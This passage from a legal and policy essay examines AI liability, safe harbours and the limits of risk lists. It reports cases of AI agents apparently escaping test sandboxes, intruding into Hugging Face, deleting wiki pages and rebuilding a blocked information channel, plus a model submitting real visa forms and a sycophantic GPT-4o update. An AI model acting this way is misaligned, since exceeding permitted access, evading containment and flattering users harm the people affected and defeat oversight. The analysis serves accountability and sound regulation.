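The Commission's position is reasonable for a model that a company later sells, because a provider can hardly assess the model's risks if it starts only after release. The position is much weaker for a research model that the company never releases. Whether the Act applies to DseWiki therefore depends on which models wrote the messages and whether OpenAI had released them. If it applies, the Commission could most easily pursue what OpenAI did after 2 August, when the Commission's enforcement powers began, including any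 delay in reporting.

#### Whether anyone could claim damages

The wiki's owner would have difficulty with a product liability claim. The 1985 Directive still governs AI products released before December 2026, and its list of damage doesn't include lost or corrupted data. The 2024 Directive does cover data that the victim doesn't use for professional purposes, but the researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, so the owner may not have suffered a material loss.

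If the agents ran on an unreleased model, OpenAI would also have a defence unrelated to lists. Both directives protect a manufacturer that proves it never put the product on the market. In *Veedfald* (2001), a case about a donated kidney that a hospital had ruined before the transplant, the Court of Justice explained that the 1985 directive's version of this defence mainly covers products that somebody else removes from the manufacturing process. It also covers uses of an unfinished product against the producer's intention, which fairly well describes an unreleased agent that leaves a test. Gori asks whether a developer should be able to rely on not having wanted the escape or should have to show what it did to prevent one.

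A negligence claim would raise that question, and Hugging Face's claim would be stronger than the wiki owner's. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Küsters adds that OpenAI had already closed a channel through which the agents were sharing information, but they rebuilt it within two days. After that, OpenAI could hardly call further trouble unforeseeable. The wiki activity began in May, so the owner would have to show how much OpenAI knew by then.

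The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported in July that Hugging Face's chief executive had asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records and commit $100 million, but neither demand was part of a lawsuit. The agents' lack of malice would matter more in a criminal case. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* explains that the basic British hacking offence requires a person to intend unauthorised access, so careless containment of the agents may not be a crime there.

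No statute in force gives OpenAI immunity for either incident. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, California's frontier AI law didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion. But having no duty to report is not a defence to a damages claim.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The company reported in early May that the update had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

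OpenAI traced the problem partly to a training change that gave weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The change weakened another training signal that had limited sycophancy. None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, so OpenAI launched it despite some expert testers' doubts, a decision it later called wrong.

#### What the rules required

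No list that bound OpenAI at the time included this failure. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models didn't begin until August 2025, and the Code of Practice was published that July. The Act's prohibitions already applied, but nothing suggests that OpenAI was using "purposefully manipulative" techniques. A signatory to the Code that released such an update today would have to consider public mental health, but might still argue that flattery isn't a systemic risk.

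OpenAI's tests are weak evidence of safety here because they were designed to find other problems. The user trial may even have been misleading. People who enjoy being flattered are likely to prefer a model that flatters them, so we would expect a positive result if the fault was present.

#### What a victim could prove

Suppose a user told ChatGPT that weekend that they had stopped taking medication for psychosis, ChatGPT praised their courage, and the user then became seriously ill. A court could well find the product defective, because people are entitled to expect a widely used assistant not to encourage something so dangerous.

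OpenAI could not plausibly argue that nobody could have discovered the fault. Researchers had published tests for sycophancy in 2023, and the company had discussed the risk internally. These facts and the expert testers' doubts also support a negligence claim. American courts generally don't let a claimant prove negligence by pointing to a later repair, so the withdrawal might not count against OpenAI. Its published account is more damaging because it describes what the company knew and decided before the launch.

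Causation is the hardest part of the claim. The faulty version was in use for only a few days, but many claimants describe harm that built up over months. Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm* describes a complaint filed in May 2026 about psychological harm during 2025. Anyone with a similar history who blamed the April update would have to separate its effects from those of earlier and later versions. Adam Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before the update, so it can't have caused his death. His parents can still argue that the version he used was too agreeable.

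The user with psychosis is in a better position because the date of the harmful reply is known. If OpenAI has kept the versions of the model from before and after the update, an expert could send each the same messages a few hundred times and compare the replies. If the old version nearly always urged the user to see a doctor and the new one seldom did, that would be good evidence that the update affected the reply. The user would still have to show that the reply influenced their decision to stay off the medication.

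No statutory safe harbour protected OpenAI in April 2025.

### A triage tool that passes its test

Suppose a company releases a tool in January 2029 that EU hospitals use to decide which emergency patients need a doctor first. A harmonised standard requires such tools to catch at least 94% of serious cases. The test includes 2,000 seriously ill patients, 40 of whom take a certain drug that slows the heart. The tool relies heavily on a racing pulse as a sign of danger.

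| Serious cases | Patients | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not taking the drug | 1,960 | 1,862 (95%) | 98 |
| Taking the drug | 40 | 20 (50%) | 20 |
| All | 2,000 | 1,882 (94.1%) | 118 |

The tool passes with two patients to spare. To see how large a group the average can hide, let f be the group's share of serious cases and r the proportion of them that the tool catches. The tool passes if

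0.95(1 − f) + rf ≥ 0.94, or f ≤ 0.01 / (0.95 − r).

If r is 50%, the group can make up 2.2% of serious cases, or 44 patients in this test. The tool could miss every patient in a group of 20 and still score 94.05%.

#### What passing proves

Annex III lists emergency patient triage, so the tool is high-risk and the delayed duties will apply to it by January 2029. The failure is unlisted because the standard doesn't mention the drug or require separate results for different patient groups.

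If the Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal, passing the test may give the company a presumption that the tool meets the Act's accuracy requirement. That presumption wouldn't extend to the company's duty to look for foreseeable risks, because a test of average accuracy doesn't cover that duty.

Passing the test gives the company a much stronger defence against some patients' claims than against others. The people who set the 94% threshold knew that even a good tool would miss some serious cases, and they decided how many were acceptable. A court could reasonably defer to that decision, as the English court did in the hip case, so any of the 98 missed patients who didn't take the drug would have a difficult claim. But nobody decided that a tool could miss half the patients on a common medicine. Against the 20 missed patients who did take the drug, the company can show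 only that its tool met the threshold on average across all patients.

These 20 patients also have good evidence of causation. At its usual error rate, the tool would have missed two of the 40 patients, so the problem with the drug accounts for about 18 of the 20 misses, or 90%. Each patient would still have to show that seeing a doctor sooner would have prevented the injury.

#### If the drug was on sale before release

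Suppose doctors had prescribed the drug for ten years and every textbook explained that it slows the heart. The company could have asked an emergency doctor which medicines hide the signs of serious illness, or sorted its test results by medicine. If the tool caught 95% of these patients, the chance of missing 20 or more out of 40 would be far below one in a trillion, so nobody who saw the figures could attribute them to chance.

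The company might reply that its test data didn't record what patients were taking. This would not support the development-risk defence, which depends on what was discoverable, not on what data the company chose to collect. The company has probably also breached its duty under Article 9 to identify foreseeable risks. An injured patient could then ask the court to presume a defect, although it is unsettled whether a breach of Article 9 has that effect. A negligence claim would probably also succeed, because breaking down the results by medicine is a small burden compared with the harm.

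#### If the drug came later

Now suppose the drug went on sale in March 2031. Nobody in the original test took it, and the tool scored 95%. The figures in the table come from a repeat test in 2032, which the tool also passes.

The company still updates the tool, so knowledge that emerged after its release counts against the development-risk defence. That could include knowledge from before the drug went on sale. If published trials showed that the drug slows the heart, a company that knew its tool relied on pulse could have predicted the problem before it affected a patient. The defence is more plausible if the drug affected the tool's results in a way that no earlier research suggested.

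Reports from hospitals would soon weaken even that argument. Article 26 of the Act requires a hospital that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately. Hennis notes that this duty applies to Annex III systems from December 2027. Suppose the tool missed five of the first ten seriously ill patients on the drug. At a normal error rate, five or more misses would happen by chance in about one in 16,000 such groups. A company checking hundreds of medicines would expect a few odd results, but this one would deserve an urgent investigation.

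A patient harmed in April 2031 might therefore lose a claim that a patient harmed by the same fault in September might win. The first patient could still recover compensation in a country that excludes the development-risk defence. Each credible report would also weaken the company's position in a negligence claim, and passing the repeat test in 2032 would not excuse it for ignoring those reports.

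#### If the tool were on sale in the United States

No EU country can offer the company immunity from these product liability claims. In the United States, its liability would depend on how the tool reached the market. If the FDA had cleared it by comparing it with an older product, *Lohr* suggests patients could sue. If the FDA had fully reviewed and approved it, *Riegel* would probably defeat a claim that the company should have designed it differently, even if nobody at the FDA had thought about the drug.

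Under the proposed RISE Act, a company that never checked for a problem with the older drug would probably keep its immunity, unless its failure to check was reckless. With the newer drug, the company would have to disclose the problem because of the hospitals' reports, or lose its immunity.

### The answers compared

| Check | DseWiki | GPT-4o update | Triage tool, older drug | Triage tool, newer drug |
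|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a list? | Loss of control is a specified risk (settled), but the event was probably not a serious incident (reading) | No duties for general-purpose models yet applied (settled) | The use is listed and the failure isn't (settled) | Same |
| What did compliance prove? | Signing the Code is not conclusive (settled). Whether the Act covers the agents at all depends on the model (reading) | Tests for other risks proved little about flattery (reading) | Average accuracy, but not an adequate search for risks (reading) | Same, including after the repeat test (reading) |
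| Defect? | A claim would probably fail for lack of covered damage, or because the model was unreleased (reading) | Probably, but causation is hard to prove (reading) | Probably (reading) | Probably (reading) |
| Undiscoverable? | Hard to argue, since the general risk was listed (reading) | No, because published tests existed (reading) | No (reading) | Perhaps for the first patients, but not once reports reveal the pattern (reading) |
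| Negligence? | Uncertain for the wiki, stronger for Hugging Face (reading) | Good evidence of carelessness, weaker evidence of causation (reading) | Probably (reading) | Probably, if the company ignores credible reports (reading) |
| Statutory shield? | None in force (settled) | None in force (settled) | None in the EU (settled). Full FDA approval would probably bar a design claim in the US (reading) | Same |

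## Writing a rule that uses a list without shielding what it omits

A drafter who dislikes the triage tool's result could refuse to protect any developer for following a list. That would avoid shielding unlisted failures but lose the advantages of a safe harbour.

### The case for protecting developers that comply

Hacker (2023), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, objects to the vagueness of the AI Act. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy from a high-risk system, and a developer can't know in advance what a judge will consider appropriate. Hacker would use harmonised standards to turn such words into numbers for each use. For example, the law could presume that a recruitment tool is accurate enough if its accuracy exceeds 80% and its F1 score exceeds 0.8. The F1 score is

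F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of suitable applicants the tool accepts, FP the number of unsuitable ones it accepts, and FN the number of suitable ones it rejects. The second number matters because accuracy can mislead. If only 100 of 1,000 applicants are suitable, a tool that rejects everyone is 90% accurate but has an F1 score of zero.

Tools above the thresholds would be in a green zone. The law could also set a red zone of presumed non-compliance, with a grey zone in between where the developer risks being found non-compliant.

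Hacker expects this certainty to help small firms most, because they can't afford as much legal advice as their large competitors. It would also free money for engineering. Without this certainty, a firm may be too cautious and keep a useful medical tool off the market, since it would pay for the tool's mistakes but receive only part of the benefit when the tool saves a life.

A safe harbour can also make companies more candid. A developer that tests for a new failure creates documents that a victim's lawyer may read to a jury, so its own lawyers may prefer that it not run the test. To overcome this reluctance, IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme.

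Ball (2025) offers a newer defence in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, written while Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the non-profit behind SB 813. Under Ball's proposal, the government would authorise competing private bodies to certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. Certification would protect those developers from damages claims over misuse by their customers. Ball argues that a single government regulator would adopt new technology slowly, lack money, and give every industry that AI threatens a place to lobby against it. Ball also wants a process that can deal with unknown problems, which a fixed list can't do.

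Ball's protection covers only misuse, so it would not help a developer whose emergency-call system misreads a whisper. But the definition of misuse needs careful drafting. OpenAI's defence in the *Raine* case includes misuse, and a broad definition would cover a distressed teenager who gets around a safeguard.

Hacker does not support a complete shield either, and would let compliance with the AI Act defeat a civil claim only if the Act fully addressed every risk of harm for which victims can claim. Hacker predicted in 2023 that it would not. On that view, breaking the Act should be enough to establish a defect or a breach of duty, but complying with it should not rule one out.

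### Six ways to limit the protection

The model clauses below assume that a legislature has decided to protect developers that meet an approved standard. In the EU, they could apply to fines and national negligence claims but could not reduce a manufacturer's liability under the Product Liability Directive.

#### Tie the protection to the hazard

The simplest limit is to apply the defence only to the kinds of failure the standard tests for. If the standard tests an emergency-call system for background noise and regional accents, the provider can use the defence when the system fails because a caller has a strong accent, but not when it fails because a caller whispers.

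> A developer may use this defence only against a claim for harm that resulted from a hazard for which the approved standard required a test. This Act does not affect any other claim.

The clause refers to a hazard because "harm" would be too broad. If it referred to harm, a list that included "injury to health" would protect the developer from liability to every injured user, whatever the cause.

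The drawback is more argument about causes. If a caller whispered in a strong accent, experts would have to work out whether the whispering or the accent confused the system, and the developer would not know until the trial whether it had a defence.

The limit can also fail if the bill uses a list written by someone else. According to BillTrack50, the Illinois bill that would grant immunity for critical harms treats a developer as compliant if it agrees to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements. Illinois would then grant immunity based on rules that Europe never meant to replace civil claims.

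#### Let the victim rebut it

A rebuttable presumption suits standards that prescribe a process, where a court can't easily say which hazards the standard covers.

> If a developer met the approved standard, a court shall presume that it took reasonable care, unless the claimant shows that a careful developer would have done more. A developer that relies on this presumption shall disclose its records of tests and complaints.

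Somebody then has to judge how good the developer's work was, which makes cases longer and less predictable. American prosecutors face a similar task, and on 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for evaluating compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI.

The right to rebut is of little use to a victim who can't see the evidence, so the clause includes disclosure. A drafter should also watch for a higher standard of proof. If the bill requires "clear and convincing" evidence, few victims of a new kind of failure will be able to provide it, and the presumption will work almost like immunity.

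#### End it when the developer should have known

A certificate that covers a whole product, as under SB 813, may keep protecting the developer long after someone discovers a danger. The rule can include a clause that ends the protection for that danger alone.

> This protection ends for a particular risk 14 days after the developer learns of it, or would have learned of it by reading published research, incident reports, and its own test results and complaints with reasonable care.

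The words "would have learned" are essential because a clause that mentioned only actual knowledge would reward a company for not looking, which is the main fault of the RISE Act. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japanese nuclear regulation before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath formal compliance.

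The developer has to pay people to follow the research and read complaints. It also can't be sure how specific a warning must be to end its protection. Vague doubts like those of the GPT-4o testers probably shouldn't end it, but a test showing that the model praised users for stopping their medication should.

The grace period is a compromise, and someone hurt during it may have no claim. For a deadly risk, the drafter could end the protection at once unless the developer warns users or switches off the feature.

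#### Require a search beyond the list

The previous clause depends on somebody finding the risk. A residual duty makes the developer look for it.

> Before release and every six months afterwards, a developer shall have people who did not build the system search for foreseeable risks that are not on the list. The developer shall record what those people tried, what they found and what the developer did in response.

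The duty to search for unlisted risks applies whether or not a risk first qualifies as "systemic". The EU's Code of Practice does require risks to qualify, which weakens its process for identifying unlisted ones. The regulator can fine a developer that doesn't search, and the legislature can make searching a condition of any protection from liability.

How much searching is enough depends partly on arithmetic. Suppose a medical chatbot invents a dose in one conversation out of 50,000. The chance of seeing this at least once in n test conversations is

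1 − (1 − 1/50,000)ⁿ.

With 10,000 conversations, the chance is 18%. It takes about 150,000 to reach 95%, and the testers must still recognise that the dose is wrong. A large company can do this with automated tests, but a hospital spin-off with three engineers may struggle. The regulator could base the minimum size of the search on the number of users and how serious the harm could be.

The duty can fail if companies treat it as a formality. A company might hire the same consultants twice a year, receive the same 40-page report and change nothing. Regulators can make this harder by asking what each search found that the last one didn't, and by occasionally running their own searches.

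#### Require reports of near misses

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes finding new risks as one use of incident reports. Near misses can reveal such risks before anyone has a reason to sue.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a near miss. Anthropic had given a model a practice copy of a US government form, and when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. The model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode.

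Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, report that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. They find that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition of a reportable incident in California's law, or the nearly identical definitions in New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, both of which take effect at the start of 2027.

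NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) offers better wording for a voluntary scheme. It defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures. This definition lists no particular actions, so it would cover the visa applications. A statute needs a second part to cover a chatbot that nearly persuades someone to stop taking insulin, because that chatbot has bypassed no control.

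> A developer shall report to the regulator, within 72 hours of discovery, any event in testing, internal use or public use in which its system bypassed a control without instruction or would probably have caused serious harm if someone had not intervened.

Such a clause will produce many trivial reports, so the regulator will need staff to sort them. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* proposes that reporting cover near misses and that the most serious ones be independently investigated.

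The larger danger is that a company may stay silent for fear that its report will be used against it. GovAI therefore recommends testing safe harbours for early, candid reports. Aviation has long had one. According to the newsletter TinyFish, American pilots and others report near misses to NASA instead of the aviation regulator, and NASA removes their names. The regulator waives fines for inadvertent violations reported within ten days, but not for accidents, crimes or repeat offenders.

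The White House seems to be moving in this direction. In October its AI task force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately, but in mid-November it urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage voluntary reports, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. A drafter who copies this idea should protect the company from a penalty based on its report without limiting victims' claims. If the same failure later injures someone, the report proves that the company knew about it.

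#### Make the list expire

The AI Act's regular reviews don't have to lead to changes in its lists. An expiry date pressures those who benefit from the protection to keep the list up to date.

> Any protection that depends on this list ends two years after the list is published, unless the regulator has reviewed the list against incident reports and new research and published a revised one. The duty to perform the listed tests continues after the protection ends.

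The clause's last words keep the whole list from expiring if an agency misses its review deadline. If the list did expire, developers could drop the tests for biological weapons. Under this clause, a late review ends developers' protection without making anyone less safe.

Frequent expiry reduces the certainty that justified the safe harbour, especially for products that take years to develop. Renewal can also become routine, and the regulator might republish the list almost unchanged. The clause therefore works better if the law requires the regulator to explain why it rejected each risk that outsiders proposed. The Illinois bill's expiry clause has a different purpose: it would end the Act if federal law imposed overlapping requirements, regardless of how old the state's own rules were.

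### Two alternatives to a list

#### Safety cases

A safety case is a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to industries such as energy and transport, where accidents between the 1960s and 1980s cast doubt on rules that told companies how to design a product but did not encourage them to assess safety as a whole.

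The developer states a safety objective, argues that the system meets it, supplies evidence for each step, and specifies the conditions under which the argument holds. An independent reviewer then examines the case, starting from the assumption that the system is unsafe. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative objective, which is that the chance of the system causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below one in ten million a year. Let K be the yearly chance of such an event from risks the developer has identified, and U the chance from all others. The developer must then show that, roughly,

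K + U < 1/10,000,000.

A list of tests covers only K. A safety case must also give reasons to believe that U is small. The developer might describe how it searched for unknown risks, or show that a safeguard such as a reliable shutdown would work whatever the cause of the failure.

No one can confirm such a small number by observation, because 95% confidence would require about 30 million years of trouble-free operation, or the equivalent across many independent systems. The number therefore depends on argument and expert judgement, and critics warn that safety cases can give false assurance. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

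A safety case can also become another list of known risks. Buhl and colleagues sketch an example which argues that a model lacks certain dangerous capabilities. If the developer imagines a catastrophe arising only from those capabilities, the argument no longer covers U. An objective about 1,000 deaths also doesn't cover one person's suicide.

The regulator needs experts who can notice a missing step in a long technical argument, and enough of them to review each important system. If the legislature gives developers immunity once their safety case is accepted, that immunity will cover every failure the reviewers didn't think of, much as full FDA approval can bar a claim about a medical device's design. A safer rule would let the court treat acceptance as evidence that the developer took care.

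#### Principles

A principles-based rule states the required result and leaves the method to the firm. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example that frontier AI systems "should be safe and secure". Such a rule covers unlisted failures from the start, so a regulator could act against a dangerously flattering chatbot even if no annex listed flattery as a risk.

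The firm may not learn what the principle required until the regulator objects. Enforcement is also expensive because the regulator must show that the firm's method was inadequate.

Schuett and colleagues would start with principles, closely supervise how developers apply them, and write more specific rules as knowledge improves. They say this depends on several assumptions, including that safety practices are still new, that frontier developers can cope with uncertainty, and that regulators with limited expertise are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. The last assumption seems right, but judging practices still takes people, so they want governments to build up regulatory capacity urgently.

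Principles are a poor basis for a safe harbour because no company can be sure it has met them. They work better as the duty itself, with a list that sets the minimum tests and a safety case in which the developer explains how it has handled risks the list omits. Small firms could still have Hacker's green zones for the few properties that a standard can measure well.

### Failures that nobody could have discovered

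All of these measures require developers to be careful, but when a new drug arrives, even the most careful developer may have no way to discover a failure in the triage tool before it harms the first patient. The law can still decide who bears that loss.

Under the **strict liability** Hacker proposes, developers and professional users of high-risk systems would pay for harm the system causes, without proof of a defect, a breach or carelessness. This would apply to systems that should harm nobody when they work properly, such as medical AI. A credit-scoring system disadvantages some applicants even when it works properly, so its operator could escape liability by showing that it did.

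Strict liability gives a company a reason to pay for research and to sell fewer risky products, even though it can't make the company prevent something undiscoverable. Hacker adds that strict liability adapts to new technology without waiting for a standards committee. To keep it affordable, Hacker would cap damages, subsidise insurance for small firms, and, for the first three years of those firms' products, presume a defect or fault unless the firm disproves it.

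The drafter must specify who is liable. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that senior figures around the Trump administration prefer liability to new safety rules, but that it is unsettled whether developers or the businesses using their models are responsible. A narrow rule also leaves some harms uncovered. According to Fortune (2026), the Illinois bill SB 3261, which Anthropic supports, would make developers liable if a model causes a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. An adult harmed in the same way would need another legal claim.

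**Compulsory insurance** makes it more likely that the company can pay. American nuclear operators have had to carry it since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. As of 2024, each site needed $500 million of private insurance. If an accident cost more than that, the owners of all the country's large reactors would contribute, for a total of about $16 billion. The Act also caps the industry's liability at that total. Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap helps victims receive money quickly but does not limit the damage an accident can do.

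In late 2025 AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Some insurers do sell AI cover, as Munich Re has since 2018.

A law that requires insurance but allows such exclusions would recreate the original problem, because which victims get paid would depend on the insurer's list. Forbidding exclusions may leave developers unable to find an insurer unless the government shares the largest losses. Better incident data would help insurers set premiums.

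**A compensation fund** pays victims directly. The US Congress created one for vaccine injuries in 1986 and finances it with a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. The injured person files a claim against the government in the Court of Federal Claims and doesn't have to prove anyone was careless.

Legislators writing AI rules could copy the vaccine injury fund's list, which makes some claims easier without excluding others. A table names injuries for each vaccine and the period in which they must appear. If a claimant's injury matches the table, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it. If the injury isn't in the table, the claimant can still win by proving that the vaccine caused it.

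The scheme has drawbacks. The law caps payments for pain and suffering at $250,000, and manufacturers receive protection from most lawsuits in return for the scheme. An AI fund with a flat levy would also charge careful and careless developers the same amount. A better fund would cover only failures that nobody could have discovered, and could recover its payments from any developer that turned out to have known. Someone who says that months of conversation with a chatbot made them ill would still find it hard to prove causation.

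### A checklist for a bill

1. **Whose claims does the protection defeat?** If the bill doesn't say, add that it does not affect claims for damages.
2. **Does it depend on what went wrong?** A certificate for the whole product protects the developer against hazards that nobody tested.
3. **Can the victim rebut it?** Check the standard of proof and whether the victim can obtain the developer's records.
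4. **When does it end?** Look for "should have known" as well as "knew", and for an expiry date that leaves the safety duties in place.
5. **Must the developer look beyond the list?** Find out who checks the search and whether that body has enough staff.
6. **Does reporting include near misses in testing and internal use?** Any protection for reports should stop at penalties.
7. **Who pays when nobody could have known?** Without an answer in the bill, the victim usually does.
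8. **What happens to three invented victims?** Try the draft on a failure the developer knew about, one it could have found and one that nobody could have found. If the first victim loses because the list didn't mention the failure, rewrite the protection.
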